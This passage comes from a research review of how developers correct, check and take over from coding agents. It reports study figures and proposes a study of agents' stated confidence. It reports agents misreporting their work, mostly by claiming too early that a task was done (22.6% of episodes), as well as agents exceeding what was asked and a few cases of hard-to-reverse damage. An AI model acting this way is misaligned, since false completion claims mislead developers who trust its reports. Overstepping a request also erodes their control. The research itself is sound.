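Correcting an agent is much more common than taking the work from it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. (More than a quarter of the sessions came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so the two studies overlap.) They identified 16,118 such episodes. The logs showed a resolution for only 1,504 of them:

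| How the problem ended | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after the developer objected | 1,376 | 91.5% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 5.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 45 | 3.0% |

The takeover figure is almost certainly too low. It includes only cases in which developers told the agent that they had undone, patched or finished the work themselves, so it misses those who edited a file without saying so. Even so, developers normally seem to object and let the agent try again. Takeovers were most common, at 13%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

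Anthropic's data suggests something similar. About 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. If that share is the same at every level of experience, users interrupted for this reason in fewer than one turn in 100, and some of them were finishing a job that had gone well.

Developers have little reason to take over when they can easily give another instruction and most errors are easy to fix. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. A driver, by contrast, can't have the car retry a bend. A study of confidence reports for coding agents should therefore count corrections and extra checks as well as takeovers, or it will miss most of what supervisors do.

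In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming too early that something was finished or working. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although developers' objections became rarer overall. A statement like "The upload succeeded" in effect reports complete confidence, which gives a busy developer a reason not to check. The study counted only claims that a developer disputed, not those that proved true, so nobody can calculate from it how often agents are right when they say their work is done.

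A recent disputed episode may be a better warning than what the agent says. When one session contained a disputed episode, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that errors cluster within sessions, though the difference may simply arise because some projects are harder than others.

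### Linking an agent's doubt to what happens next

None of these studies of coding agents compared an agent's stated confidence with whether the developer then took over and how the task ended. Cognition's comparison of Devin's green and red tasks comes closest, but it leaves out what the developer did between the rating and the outcome. A developer might make the rating look more accurate than it was by giving up early on a red task, or less accurate by completing it through extra work.

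A better study could use *AgentLogs* (2026), which contains the logs and outcomes of 635,886 sessions in which agents, nearly all of them GitHub's Copilot, worked on public software projects. Researchers could find each statement of doubt and check whether the developer changed the code afterwards and whether the project accepted the code. Hard tasks would complicate the analysis because they make agents more likely to express doubt and developers more likely to step in, even if no developer reads the message. To test whether the message itself makes a difference, a company could have its agent record its confidence in every session but show it to only a randomly chosen half of developers, then compare the two groups' checks, takeovers and results over several months.
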